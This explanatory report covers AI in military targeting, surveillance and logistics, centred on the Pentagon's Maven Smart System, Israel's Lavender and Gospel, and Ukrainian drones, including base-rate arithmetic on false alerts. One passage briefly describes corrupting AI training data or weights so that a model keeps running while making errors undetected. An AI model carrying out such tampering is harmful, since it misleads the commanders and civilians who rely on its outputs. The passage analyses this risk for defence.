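# Military decisions at machine speed: AI in targeting, logistics and surveillance, attacks on its training infrastructure, and the risk of escalation

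## What does it mean to make military decisions at machine speed?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, propose targets, plan operations and manage supplies. Some of this work now runs at machine speed, meaning that sensing, deciding or acting happens too fast for a person to examine each step before the next. This can be true for a radar operator facing an incoming missile or a planner facing a list of two thousand possible targets, so no fixed number of seconds defines machine speed.

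### From many systems to one screen

In past American campaigns in the Middle East, an F-16 pilot could circle an assigned area for hours while waiting for permission to release a weapon. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* attributes this account to Heather Penny, an F-16 pilot and a fellow at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies. The commander who had to give the order was also waiting, while analysts went through drone video, satellite images and maps, and other staff checked which weapons were in the region, which aircraft could deliver them in time and whether those aircraft would need a refuelling tanker. This work was spread across eight or nine separate systems, and people moved the results between them by hand. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions paper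 printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that his side spent about 3 percent of its time analysing data and 97 percent gathering it.

When a user makes the same decision on the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of that project, image-recognition software has already gone through the video and put a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects the target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite imagery now see it in minutes with the detections already marked, according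 to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

Much of the time saved had been spent retrieving and passing along information, work that few analysts will miss. A person can still keep up when each target takes a few minutes. The difficulty starts when many yellow boxes arrive at once. An officer with sixty proposals to clear in an hour has one minute for each, which is too little to review hours of drone video. The officer still makes the decision, but relies on steps that no person has examined.

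### The kill chain and the decision loop

The kill chain is the series of steps involved in striking a target. American doctrine usually counts six: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon and get approval, engage, and assess the damage. A failure at any step stops the rest. For example, if a drone loses sight of a truck between tracking and engagement, the strike can't go ahead even if it has been approved.

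*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes targeting more broadly, as a cycle of four phases condensed from several countries' published doctrines: setting the goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the effect. The phases overlap and sometimes run backwards. Force is used only in the third, but the decision to use it can begin in either of the first two. So a program that ranks possible targets on Monday has helped shape a strike on Thursday, regardless of who launches it.

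The kill chain describes a single attack. To describe a contest between two sides, officers more often use the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which the American air force colonel John Boyd developed from his thinking about fighter combat. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients himself by using training and expectations to interpret what he sees, decides on a manoeuvre and acts. The act changes the situation, so the loop starts again. Boyd argued that whoever completes the loop faster gains a growing advantage, because the slower pilot keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

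This leads to the belief that the faster side wins, and part of it is hard to dispute. A missile launcher that fires and drives away within ten minutes is safe from an army that needs an hour to approve a strike. The US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025) made the belief official in its AI strategy of January 2026. "Speed wins," the Department of War (2026) told its senior leaders, though it chiefly meant speed in adopting new software and learning from it. One project in the strategy is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in "hours not years". The department also accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend, because it considers the risks of moving too slowly to be greater.

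The weak point in the argument is the second step of Boyd's loop. Going round the loop faster helps only if the picture of the situation is right, and more data does not guarantee that. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that feeding noisy data into these systems without quality checks can add to the fog of war for commanders, and that compressed timelines cause cognitive problems of their own. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate what they are shown (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to the CSIS explainer, however, Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgment. Which view is right depends on how people behave with a particular tool under a particular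 workload, which Boyd's loop does not describe.

### Weapons that act and software that advises

Two kinds of technology go by the name of military AI, and they are fast for different reasons.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are useful in missile defence, where a crew may not have time to discuss a response. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second, first detected thirty kilometres away, arrives in half a minute. A weapon that needs no constant radio link can also work where the enemy is jamming communications. Autonomous weapons do not need AI in the modern sense, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that some classifications include landmines.

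A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. It may describe (flag a vehicle in a video), predict (forecast where a column of troops is heading) or recommend (propose a target, or a weapon to use against it). It speeds up the person's decision without replacing them. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) keep the term because it is in common use, but argue that such a system sometimes diminishes the user's role rather than supporting it.

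The difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters most when something goes wrong. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian car for a military one attacks it unless something intervenes, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of an autonomous weapon therefore depends on limits set before launch on target type, area and duration, while the safety of a decision-support system depends on whether the user can question and reject its recommendations.

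Autonomous weapons still involve a human decision, but people make it earlier and in general terms, by specifying a type of target. The weapon then applies that description to whatever its sensors pick up. An observer cannot always tell from the hardware whether a system is autonomous. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a switch that changes it from a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, to an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

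### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate human control of weapons describe it in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person watches the weapon and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets on its own after activation.

The Pentagon has its own terms for these in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains how the terms in the January 2023 version correspond: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, human-supervised weapons have one on the loop, and autonomous weapons have none in it. The categories depend on what the operator does and very little on how advanced the technology is. A "fire and forget" missile that steers itself to its target still counts as semi-autonomous, because a person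 chose the target before launch.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear in some cases. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) tests that phrase with a hypothetical case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. The operator selected the formation, but it no longer exists, and the drones would have to work out which tanks had belonged to it. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

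The US directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to steer the weapon or approve every shot. The US government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because the right level of judgment differs between defending a ship and attacking a town, for example. Other countries and campaigners prefer phrases such as "meaningful human control", which are no more exact. The directive applies only to weapons, so software that just recommends a target can fall outside it.

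All of these labels become less reliable at machine speed. The right to stop an attack is useful only if there is time to use it, and a supervisor watching a four-second engagement is on the loop mainly in name. A person who must approve each strike has more control, provided there is time to examine the reasons for it.

### How a model is made and used

Older military software follows rules that a programmer wrote. For example, it calculates how far an aircraft can fly by putting the fuel level and speed into a formula. Most of what people now call AI works from examples. Nadibaidze and colleagues use "AI" to mean techniques that extract statistical patterns from large datasets by adjusting parameters in response to feedback.

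Take a program that finds tanks in aerial photographs. It starts with data: many thousands of images, in which people have marked the tanks. The model itself is a long calculation that turns an image into an answer, and its result depends on a large set of internal numbers called weights. At first the weights are more or less random and so are the answers. Training is the process of computing better ones. The computer runs an image through the model, compares the answer with the human label, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes that change and moves on, millions of times over. In symbols, training looks for the weights $w$ that make the average error small:

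$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ images, $y_i$ is its correct label, $f(x_i; w)$ is the model's answer and $L$ measures how wrong the answer is. The formula contains nothing specific to tanks, so the weights $w$ come to reflect any regularities in the pictures that help reduce the error, including accidental ones, such as a type of terrain that appeared in most of the tank photographs.

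Inference means running the finished model on new data, such as an image, to get an answer. Each run takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took. Inference leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a model in service does not ordinarily learn from what its sensors record. If the enemy paints its tanks differently or covers them with netting, the model may become less accurate, which engineers call model drift. To correct this, engineers collect newer data, retrain the model and send out the new weights to replace the old ones.

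Large language models, which power chatbots, learn in much the same way, but from vast amounts of web text, books and computer code. Armed forces rarely build these models themselves. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon would customise commercial models with its own data and build its own where necessary, Defense One reported. The Department of War wants its users to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. But for weapons, an older rule, Directive 3000.09, requires new testing after a change to how the system operates, including a change that comes from machine learning.

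### What stays behind and what travels

Training a leading language model uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and as much electricity as a town. It happens in large, fixed buildings that are usually far from any front and owned by a private company. A model's training infrastructure consists of the data stores, computing centres, power, software and staff needed to train or retrain it.

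Inference can happen in more places. A small image-recognition model fits on a chip inside a drone, so the drone can keep recognising targets after losing its radio link. The largest language models need racks of servers to answer a question, so a headquarters normally reaches them over a network. Software like Maven may be viewed on a screen in a tent, but what it shows depends on satellites, data links and distant servers. The January strategy promises more computing "from datacenters to the edge", where the edge means the vehicles, aircraft and small units at or near the fighting.

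AI systems deployed in the field still depend on computing centres, but the dependence takes effect more slowly. A drone carries a fixed copy of the model's weights, and any improvement has to be made in a computing centre and then delivered to the drone.

An enemy can try to weaken military AI by attacking its data, its algorithms (including the trained weights) or its computing power. Kunertova, in a study run by the Atlantic Council with the office of NATO's chief scientist, calls these the "AI triad" and describes cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks on each. An attacker might tamper with training data, blind or deceive the sensors that supply new data, steal the weights, or damage data centres, cables and satellites. She judges that these weaknesses are the same in kind as those of other military computer systems, but that an army loses more from them once it depends on AI to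 see and decide. She also considers the human user more vulnerable than any part of the triad.

Two kinds of attack on model training differ in how soon the victim is likely to notice them. A denial attack destroys or cuts off training infrastructure, which the victim soon notices because new models or updates stop arriving. A corruption attack secretly changes training data or weights. It may go undetected for a long time because the model still runs, though it makes errors. Washington has begun to treat data centres and models as things to defend. The June 2026 memorandum told national security agencies to guard the most advanced models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

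### Escalation

Escalation is a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a line at least one side considers important. The line may involve a border, a type of weapon or a class of target, and the two sides may not agree on where it is. An attacker might see a strike on a computing centre in a country's interior as modest sabotage, while the victim sees it as an attack on the homeland.

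Inadvertent escalation is escalation caused by deliberate acts whose effect on the other side was not intended or foreseen. A commander might bomb a radar to clear a path for aircraft, unaware that the enemy also relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack. The bombing goes to plan, but the commander has misjudged how the enemy will interpret it.

Whether AI makes such errors more likely is disputed. Kunertova concludes from expert interviews, a workshop and invented scenarios that governments will base their response on the target, the damage and the deaths, whether or not AI was involved. But she expects the speed and opacity of these systems to make it easier for one side to misread the other.

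## How does AI turn surveillance into targets?

More is publicly known about the American Maven Smart System than about any other software that turns surveillance into targets. The Pentagon demonstrates it on video, and the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson wrote a book about it after long interviews with its builders.

### Project Maven

When the Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017, its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman and Manson (2026) mention five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. By 2019, the footage from the Middle East totaled more than four million hours, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues.

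Project Maven began with image recognition. Thousands of people labelled the training pictures, and in December 2017 the team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to search video from small ScanEagle drones. After a week it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says that analysts in Somalia tried an early version of Maven's software and soon stopped using it. The software processed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and it flagged nearly everything. The Maven team sent someone to work beside the analysts and adjust details such as whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinions began to change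 when the algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

*AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) recounts that Google, Maven's main early contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Drew Cukor, the project's chief, then went to the data-analysis company Palantir with a broader idea. He wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a dot, get its coordinates and attack it. That map became the Maven Smart System, which draws on many feeds, including Maven's detection algorithms.

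A May 2024 contract extended the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five of the Pentagon's combatant commands, the headquarters that run its operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A Pentagon official told a conference that the system had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

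### One launcher, from sensor to strike

Suppose a lorry-mounted missile launcher is parked beside a warehouse. The example is hypothetical, but American officials and researchers have described the steps that follow.

People decide where satellites and drones look, and software gathers the recordings along with radar signals, intercepted communications and documents. In 2024, the version of Maven used by Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. No staff could review all this by hand. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

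Computer vision therefore views the imagery first and puts a labelled box around anything that resembles the launchers in its training data. Accounts of how well this works differ. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran this part of Maven, claimed that the agency's models match or beat people at detecting and tracking objects. Manson reported in Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and much less often in snow. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that soldiers in the same corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had its developers improve it.

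Maven then shows the box on a map with whatever else its feeds contain about that spot. Perhaps a radar satellite detected a metal object of the right length there last night, and someone used a military radio there this morning. Combining sources this way is called fusion. Software can match reports by place and time, but an analyst still has to judge whether they concern the same launcher. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, drawing on Manson's book, mentions Maven images in Ukraine that were off by as much as 50 metres. An error that large could direct a strike at a warehouse full of workers instead of the launcher.

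The analyst also accepts or rejects the label, which is a much narrower decision than whether anyone may attack. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a survivor said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers driving home, an account the US military rejects. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

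Once staff have narrowed the detections to lawful targets, software can help prioritize them. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Somebody has to decide what counts as important. A missile launcher goes near the top if the commander is most worried about missiles, but it may wait if the main concern is enemy communications.

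Maven ranks the weapons within reach and suggests a munition and a direction of approach. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists estimates of collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and their property, among the tasks that AI tools perform or assist with. Once a commander approves the strike, Maven sends the target data to whoever will fire. According to the Department of War, a rocket-launcher crew received such data in a recent exercise while practising rapid deployment from a transport plane.

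After the strike, analysts look at new images and record the damage. Maven can turn their reports into a new target list within minutes, Klare writes. This saves time, but mistakes in the reports carry over to the new list. If an analyst looking through smoke records the wrecked launcher as intact, it goes back on the list, and a second crew risks its life to strike it again.

Manson found that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision loop where a human took part. With Maven, software replaced the human at three points and left a human supervising at another. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so this division may have changed since. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

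### What language models added

Palantir connected Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven in late 2024, though the Pentagon has since moved to replace Anthropic. Language models do a different job from the software that draws the boxes. Manson told Bateman that they speed up the work that leads to a quick decision, rather than finding the targets.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that a language model can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. So an officer who doesn't know how to query a database could ask in plain English which launchers have returned to the same warehouse this month. Batir also said that the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes other uses: analysing files that users upload, building assistants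 for particular tasks and checking the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with an ally.

That last use is the hardest to check. An analyst can compare a box labelled "launcher" with the photograph underneath it, but no photograph shows why the enemy moved the launcher. A fluent paragraph explaining the move may be wrong even if every detection behind it is right.

### How much faster?

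The most specific evidence on Maven's benefits comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps started in 2020. In the basic drill, as the corps's General John Cogbill described it (MeriTalk, 2024), participants use AI to find a possible target and pass it digitally to a unit that can shoot. The exercises start with simulations and build up to live fire at practice targets.

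Probasco interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the preparatory sessions. She reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. She chose not to publish operational details, so her study contains no timings or error rates for either cell. The comparison shows that about a hundredth of the people did comparable work, not that they did it a hundred times faster. The cell was also working on practice targets, which do not try to deceive anyone.

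Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

The best-known speed figures are less well supported. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further fivefold increase. If the two multiply, targeting would be fifty times faster, but CSIS, which repeats the figures, gives no baseline or method of measurement. The figures are best read as an estimate from an official whose agency helped build the system.

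The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If forces without Maven managed about half as much in 2003, the tenfold claim cannot simply be about how many targets the United States could hit in a day. Preparation also counts for a lot, since Caine said that hundreds of the first targets were preplanned and so did not have to be found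 quickly.

After 38 days the total had passed 13,000. More than 4,000 of these were dynamic targets, meaning ones that emerged during the fighting, Caine said in IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. The rate of about 105 dynamic targets a day is probably the better measure of what fast software can do, because a launcher that has just come out of a tunnel can be gone before a three-day planning cycle ends.

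The number of targets per day fell as the war went on. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, and later editions give over 11,000 by day 29 and over 13,000 by day 38. Those rounded totals imply about 420 targets a day between day 2 and day 13, and about 220 a day over the last nine days. Nothing suggests that Maven slowed down. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that President Trump was already saying on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target".

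In the same report Cooper says that AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or days, though he names no system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven in September with helping to strike the 13,000 targets. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, also links Maven to the tempo of the campaign, but bases this on press reports. RUSI considers the rate of precision strikes unprecedented in modern American history. There is little doubt that the campaign was fast, but it is unclear how much of that speed came from AI. Aircraft, munitions and years of earlier intelligence work all contributed, and the people best placed to separate these causes run Maven or sell it.

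### Why most alerts can be wrong

The number of targets struck doesn't show how many alerts were correct. The number of correct alerts depends as much on how rare real targets are as on how good the software is.

Take an invented example. A surveillance system sees 100,000 objects, and 500 of them are real targets. The software detects 95 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest. It therefore finds 475 of the 500 targets. But there are 99,500 other objects, and 1 percent of those is 995. The analysts receive 1,470 alerts, of which about a third are right:

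$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.95 \times 500}{0.95 \times 500 + 0.01 \times 99{,}500} = \frac{475}{1{,}470} \approx 0.32$$

A salesman could truthfully call the same software 99 percent accurate, because it classifies 98,980 of the 100,000 objects correctly. Almost all of those are ordinary cars and sheds that it rightly ignores. An officer who takes this to mean that 99 of every 100 alerts are real targets would be badly wrong.

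The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how common targets are. If only 50 of the 100,000 objects are targets, fewer than 5 percent of the alerts are right, even though the software hasn't changed. This could happen when a unit moves from a front line full of armour to a city, or late in a campaign when it has already destroyed most of the targets. Cutting false alarms raises that share far more than catching the last few targets does. With 500 targets and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, about 83 percent of the alerts are right.

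A system with many false alerts can still be useful. This one has reduced 100,000 objects to 1,470, which people can check if they have time. One analyst spending a minute on each would need just over 24 hours. The danger is that people will treat the 1,470 objects as targets before anyone has checked them.

### When a second source helps

Fusion can remove most false alerts if the second source makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose analysts compare the 1,470 alerts with intercepted radio signals, and find a matching signal for 90 percent of the real targets and, by coincidence, for 5 percent of the false alerts. That leaves about 428 real targets and 50 false ones, so about nine in ten of the remaining alerts are right. The comparison also removes 47 or 48 real targets that were not transmitting.

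The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds. Before anyone looks, the odds that an object is a target are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199. Each source multiplies the odds by the ratio between how often it responds to a real target and how often it responds to anything else:

$$\frac{1}{199} \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \approx 8.6$$

Odds of 8.6 to 1 are a probability of about 90 percent. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that the second source is no more likely to be wrong when the camera is wrong.

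Often the sources are not independent. A good decoy launcher has the right shape to fool a camera and enough metal to fool a radar. Two image-recognition models trained on the same pictures may share a weakness, such as mistaking fuel tankers for launchers. Sometimes the second source is a copy of the first. For example, one agency reports a suspected launcher, another puts the report in a database, and an analyst takes the database entry for confirmation. Sensors that confirm a building is there also don't correct an outdated record of its use. Officials blame such a record for the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war.

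In the worst case, the second source confirms false alerts as readily as true ones. If it confirms 90 percent of both, about 428 real targets and 896 false ones remain. About a third of the alerts are right, the same share as before, but each now has two sources and looks more convincing. The number of feeds on a screen, whether 2 or 179, is therefore a poor guide to how well supported a target is, and analysts need to know where each report originally came from.

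### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Maven's vision software mainly detects objects. Israel has reportedly also used AI to identify people as targets, and a photograph is much less useful for confirming that a person is a target than for confirming that an object is.

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in a 2023 interview that it produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the army had previously produced about 50 a year. That is a far bigger increase than anyone claims for Maven, though Kochavi was describing a project from his own time in command. The army acknowledges using the Gospel and says an intelligence analyst compares the system's recommendations with their own identification of targets.

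Lavender is more disputed. Most of what is known about it comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found about 90 percent correct and then allowed wide use of the list. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man.

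The reported 90 percent is the share of flagged people who were militants, compared with 32 percent for the hypothetical system above. But if that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. A reviewer can recognise a woman's voice on a recording in twenty seconds, but needs far longer to find out whether a man belongs to Hamas. The officers also said the software mistook police, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name for militants.

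Clues about people are also especially likely to share a cause. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, which suggests looking for signs such as frequent changes of phone or address. A person who does both in peacetime might be hiding, but in a war that drives most of the population from their homes, many people do both because they have been displaced, so the second clue adds little to the first.

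The Israeli army rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides may partly be using different words for the same software, since a database that combines many signs of militancy can easily produce a score. But they flatly disagree about how much checking took place. Nobody outside the army has been able to examine the sample behind the 90 percent figure or the records of individual decisions.

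Before 2023, the US National Security Agency's Skynet programme had reportedly already used travel and contact patterns from Pakistan's mobile phone network to score people as possible couriers for terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that these scores were probably only one part of choosing targets.

### Ukraine: shared data and guided drones

Ukraine was an early wartime test for Maven. After Russia invaded in February 2022, American officers in Europe set up a targeting cell to help the Ukrainians. The algorithms did badly at first because nobody had prepared them for Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans collected more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight, using images of the long column of Russian armour heading for Kyiv. Bateman and Manson describe how the cell then passed locations to the Ukrainians, avoiding the word "target"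 for legal reasons. The Ukrainians sometimes decided to act within seconds of an American detection.

Ukraine has since built its own systems. Its Delta software puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map, much as Maven does. Ukraine also has a huge stock of combat video, which armies at peace lack. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected two million hours of footage from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022. Such footage is excellent training material because it shows real vehicles under real camouflage, often filmed through smoke or with a failing signal.

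Ukraine's most practical use of AI may be in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link just as a drone nears its target. With onboard guidance software, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the drone then follows that vehicle by itself. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar put the hit rate at 70 to 80 percent with such guidance and 10 to 20 percent under manual control. These are field estimates, and results must vary with the weather, the pilot and the jamming.

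Following a vehicle that a pilot has already picked out is far easier for a drone than finding a target itself. The pilot has done the searching, so the base-rate problem hardly arises. American attempts to make drones find targets by themselves have gone less well. The Pentagon trained Maven algorithms to recognise Chinese warships and tried to put them on drones, but spray on a camera lens could make the software lose track of a ship. The algorithms also arrived late and were hard to install on different companies' drones. In March 2026, Manson concluded that automatic target recognition on these drones had not succeeded.

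### What is known about Russia and China

Evidence on Russia comes largely from wreckage and from Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carries a small Nvidia computer, navigates by comparing its camera view with stored images, and can search for and select targets by itself. Others can inspect the computer, but it is much harder to establish from a crashed drone how often it chooses a target without a pilot, or how often it chooses correctly. Ukraine also has an interest in stressing the threat. Far less is public about whether Russian headquarters have anything like Maven.

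More is known about China's plans than about its capabilities. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes against them. This closely resembles what the United States wants from Maven. Fear of China also helped justify Maven, although Manson notes that American documents discussed this kind of warfare before Chinese ones did.

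Chinese specialists sound less confident than the concept suggests. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for CSET, found that they worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the results. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat footage comparable to Ukraine's. It can train models on exercises, satellite images and other countries' wars, but public sources do not show how well those models would recognise an enemy that is trying to hide.

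## What does AI do in military logistics and planning?

An army that finds targets faster also uses up shells, fuel and spare parts faster. Armed forces also use AI to forecast what units will need, predict which machines will break down, schedule deliveries and draft plans for commanders to choose from.

### Forecasting what units will need

Supply forecasting software starts with records of past use, such as how many rounds each gun fired, how much fuel each truck burned and which parts mechanics ordered. It combines these records with commanders' plans to estimate how much of each item a unit will need, where and by when. A supply officer then decides whether to order the items.

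Suppose an artillery battalion has 18 guns that each fire 100 rounds a day. Deliveries take three days, and the battalion wants one day's rounds in reserve. It should reorder when its stock falls to

$$R = dL + s = 1{,}800 \times 3 + 1{,}800 = 7{,}200$$

where $d$ is daily demand, $L$ is the delivery time in days and $s$ is the reserve. The hard part is knowing $d$. If better targeting doubles the rate of fire and nobody updates the forecast, 7,200 rounds last two days and the guns stand silent for a third.

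American artillery units report their stocks, consumption and expected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours. According to *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A forecast based on them repeats their errors, and an enemy who secretly altered them could cause shells to be delivered to the wrong place.

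The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts, fuel and food for the American forces, put the accuracy of its demand planning at about 60 percent in early 2026. It hopes AI will raise this to 85 percent. Inaccurate forecasts either fill warehouses with unneeded parts or leave aircraft waiting for parts. The 60 percent figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not whether AI can achieve it.

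### Predicting breakdowns

Mechanics traditionally replace an aircraft part on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings, flying hours and repair records to estimate the chance that a particular part will fail soon. The estimate comes from a model trained on the histories of parts that did and did not fail. A maintenance officer sees the estimate and decides whether to ground the aircraft.

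The estimate alone doesn't settle the matter. Say that replacing a helicopter part early grounds the aircraft for 10 hours, while an unexpected failure on the ground puts it out of action for 100. With a probability of failure $p$, early replacement saves time on average when

$$100p > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.1$$

On the eve of an evacuation, a commander may need every helicopter so badly that it makes sense to keep one in service despite a 20 percent risk that a part will fail. If that failure could cause a crash, even a 1 percent risk might be too high. The same prediction can lead to different decisions because the consequences of being wrong vary, and someone has to judge how serious they are.

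Predictive maintenance is in regular use. *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026) lists it among the US Air Force's current applications. The service's main tool, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), combines sensor data with maintenance records. In 2025 the Air Force raised the ceiling on the PANDA contract from $100 million to $450 million. The results are less well documented than the spending. In December 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and did not consistently measure its results.

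War also makes the predictions harder. Helicopters fly more hours in more dust and are repaired more hastily, so a model trained on peacetime records may become less accurate when mechanics depend on it most.

### Moving supplies under attack

Software that plans deliveries needs data on what each unit has ordered, what each depot holds, which trucks and drivers are free, which roads are open, and how dangerous those roads are. It produces a schedule that assigns loads to vehicles and vehicles to routes. A logistics officer approves the schedule after checking with the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross.

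American planners had software of this kind in the 1991 Gulf War. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and it produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that funded it, later said DART alone had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. DART searched for workable schedules and did not learn from examples. Its task was easier than planning near the front, because Iraq did little to stop the ships and aircraft that carried the cargo.

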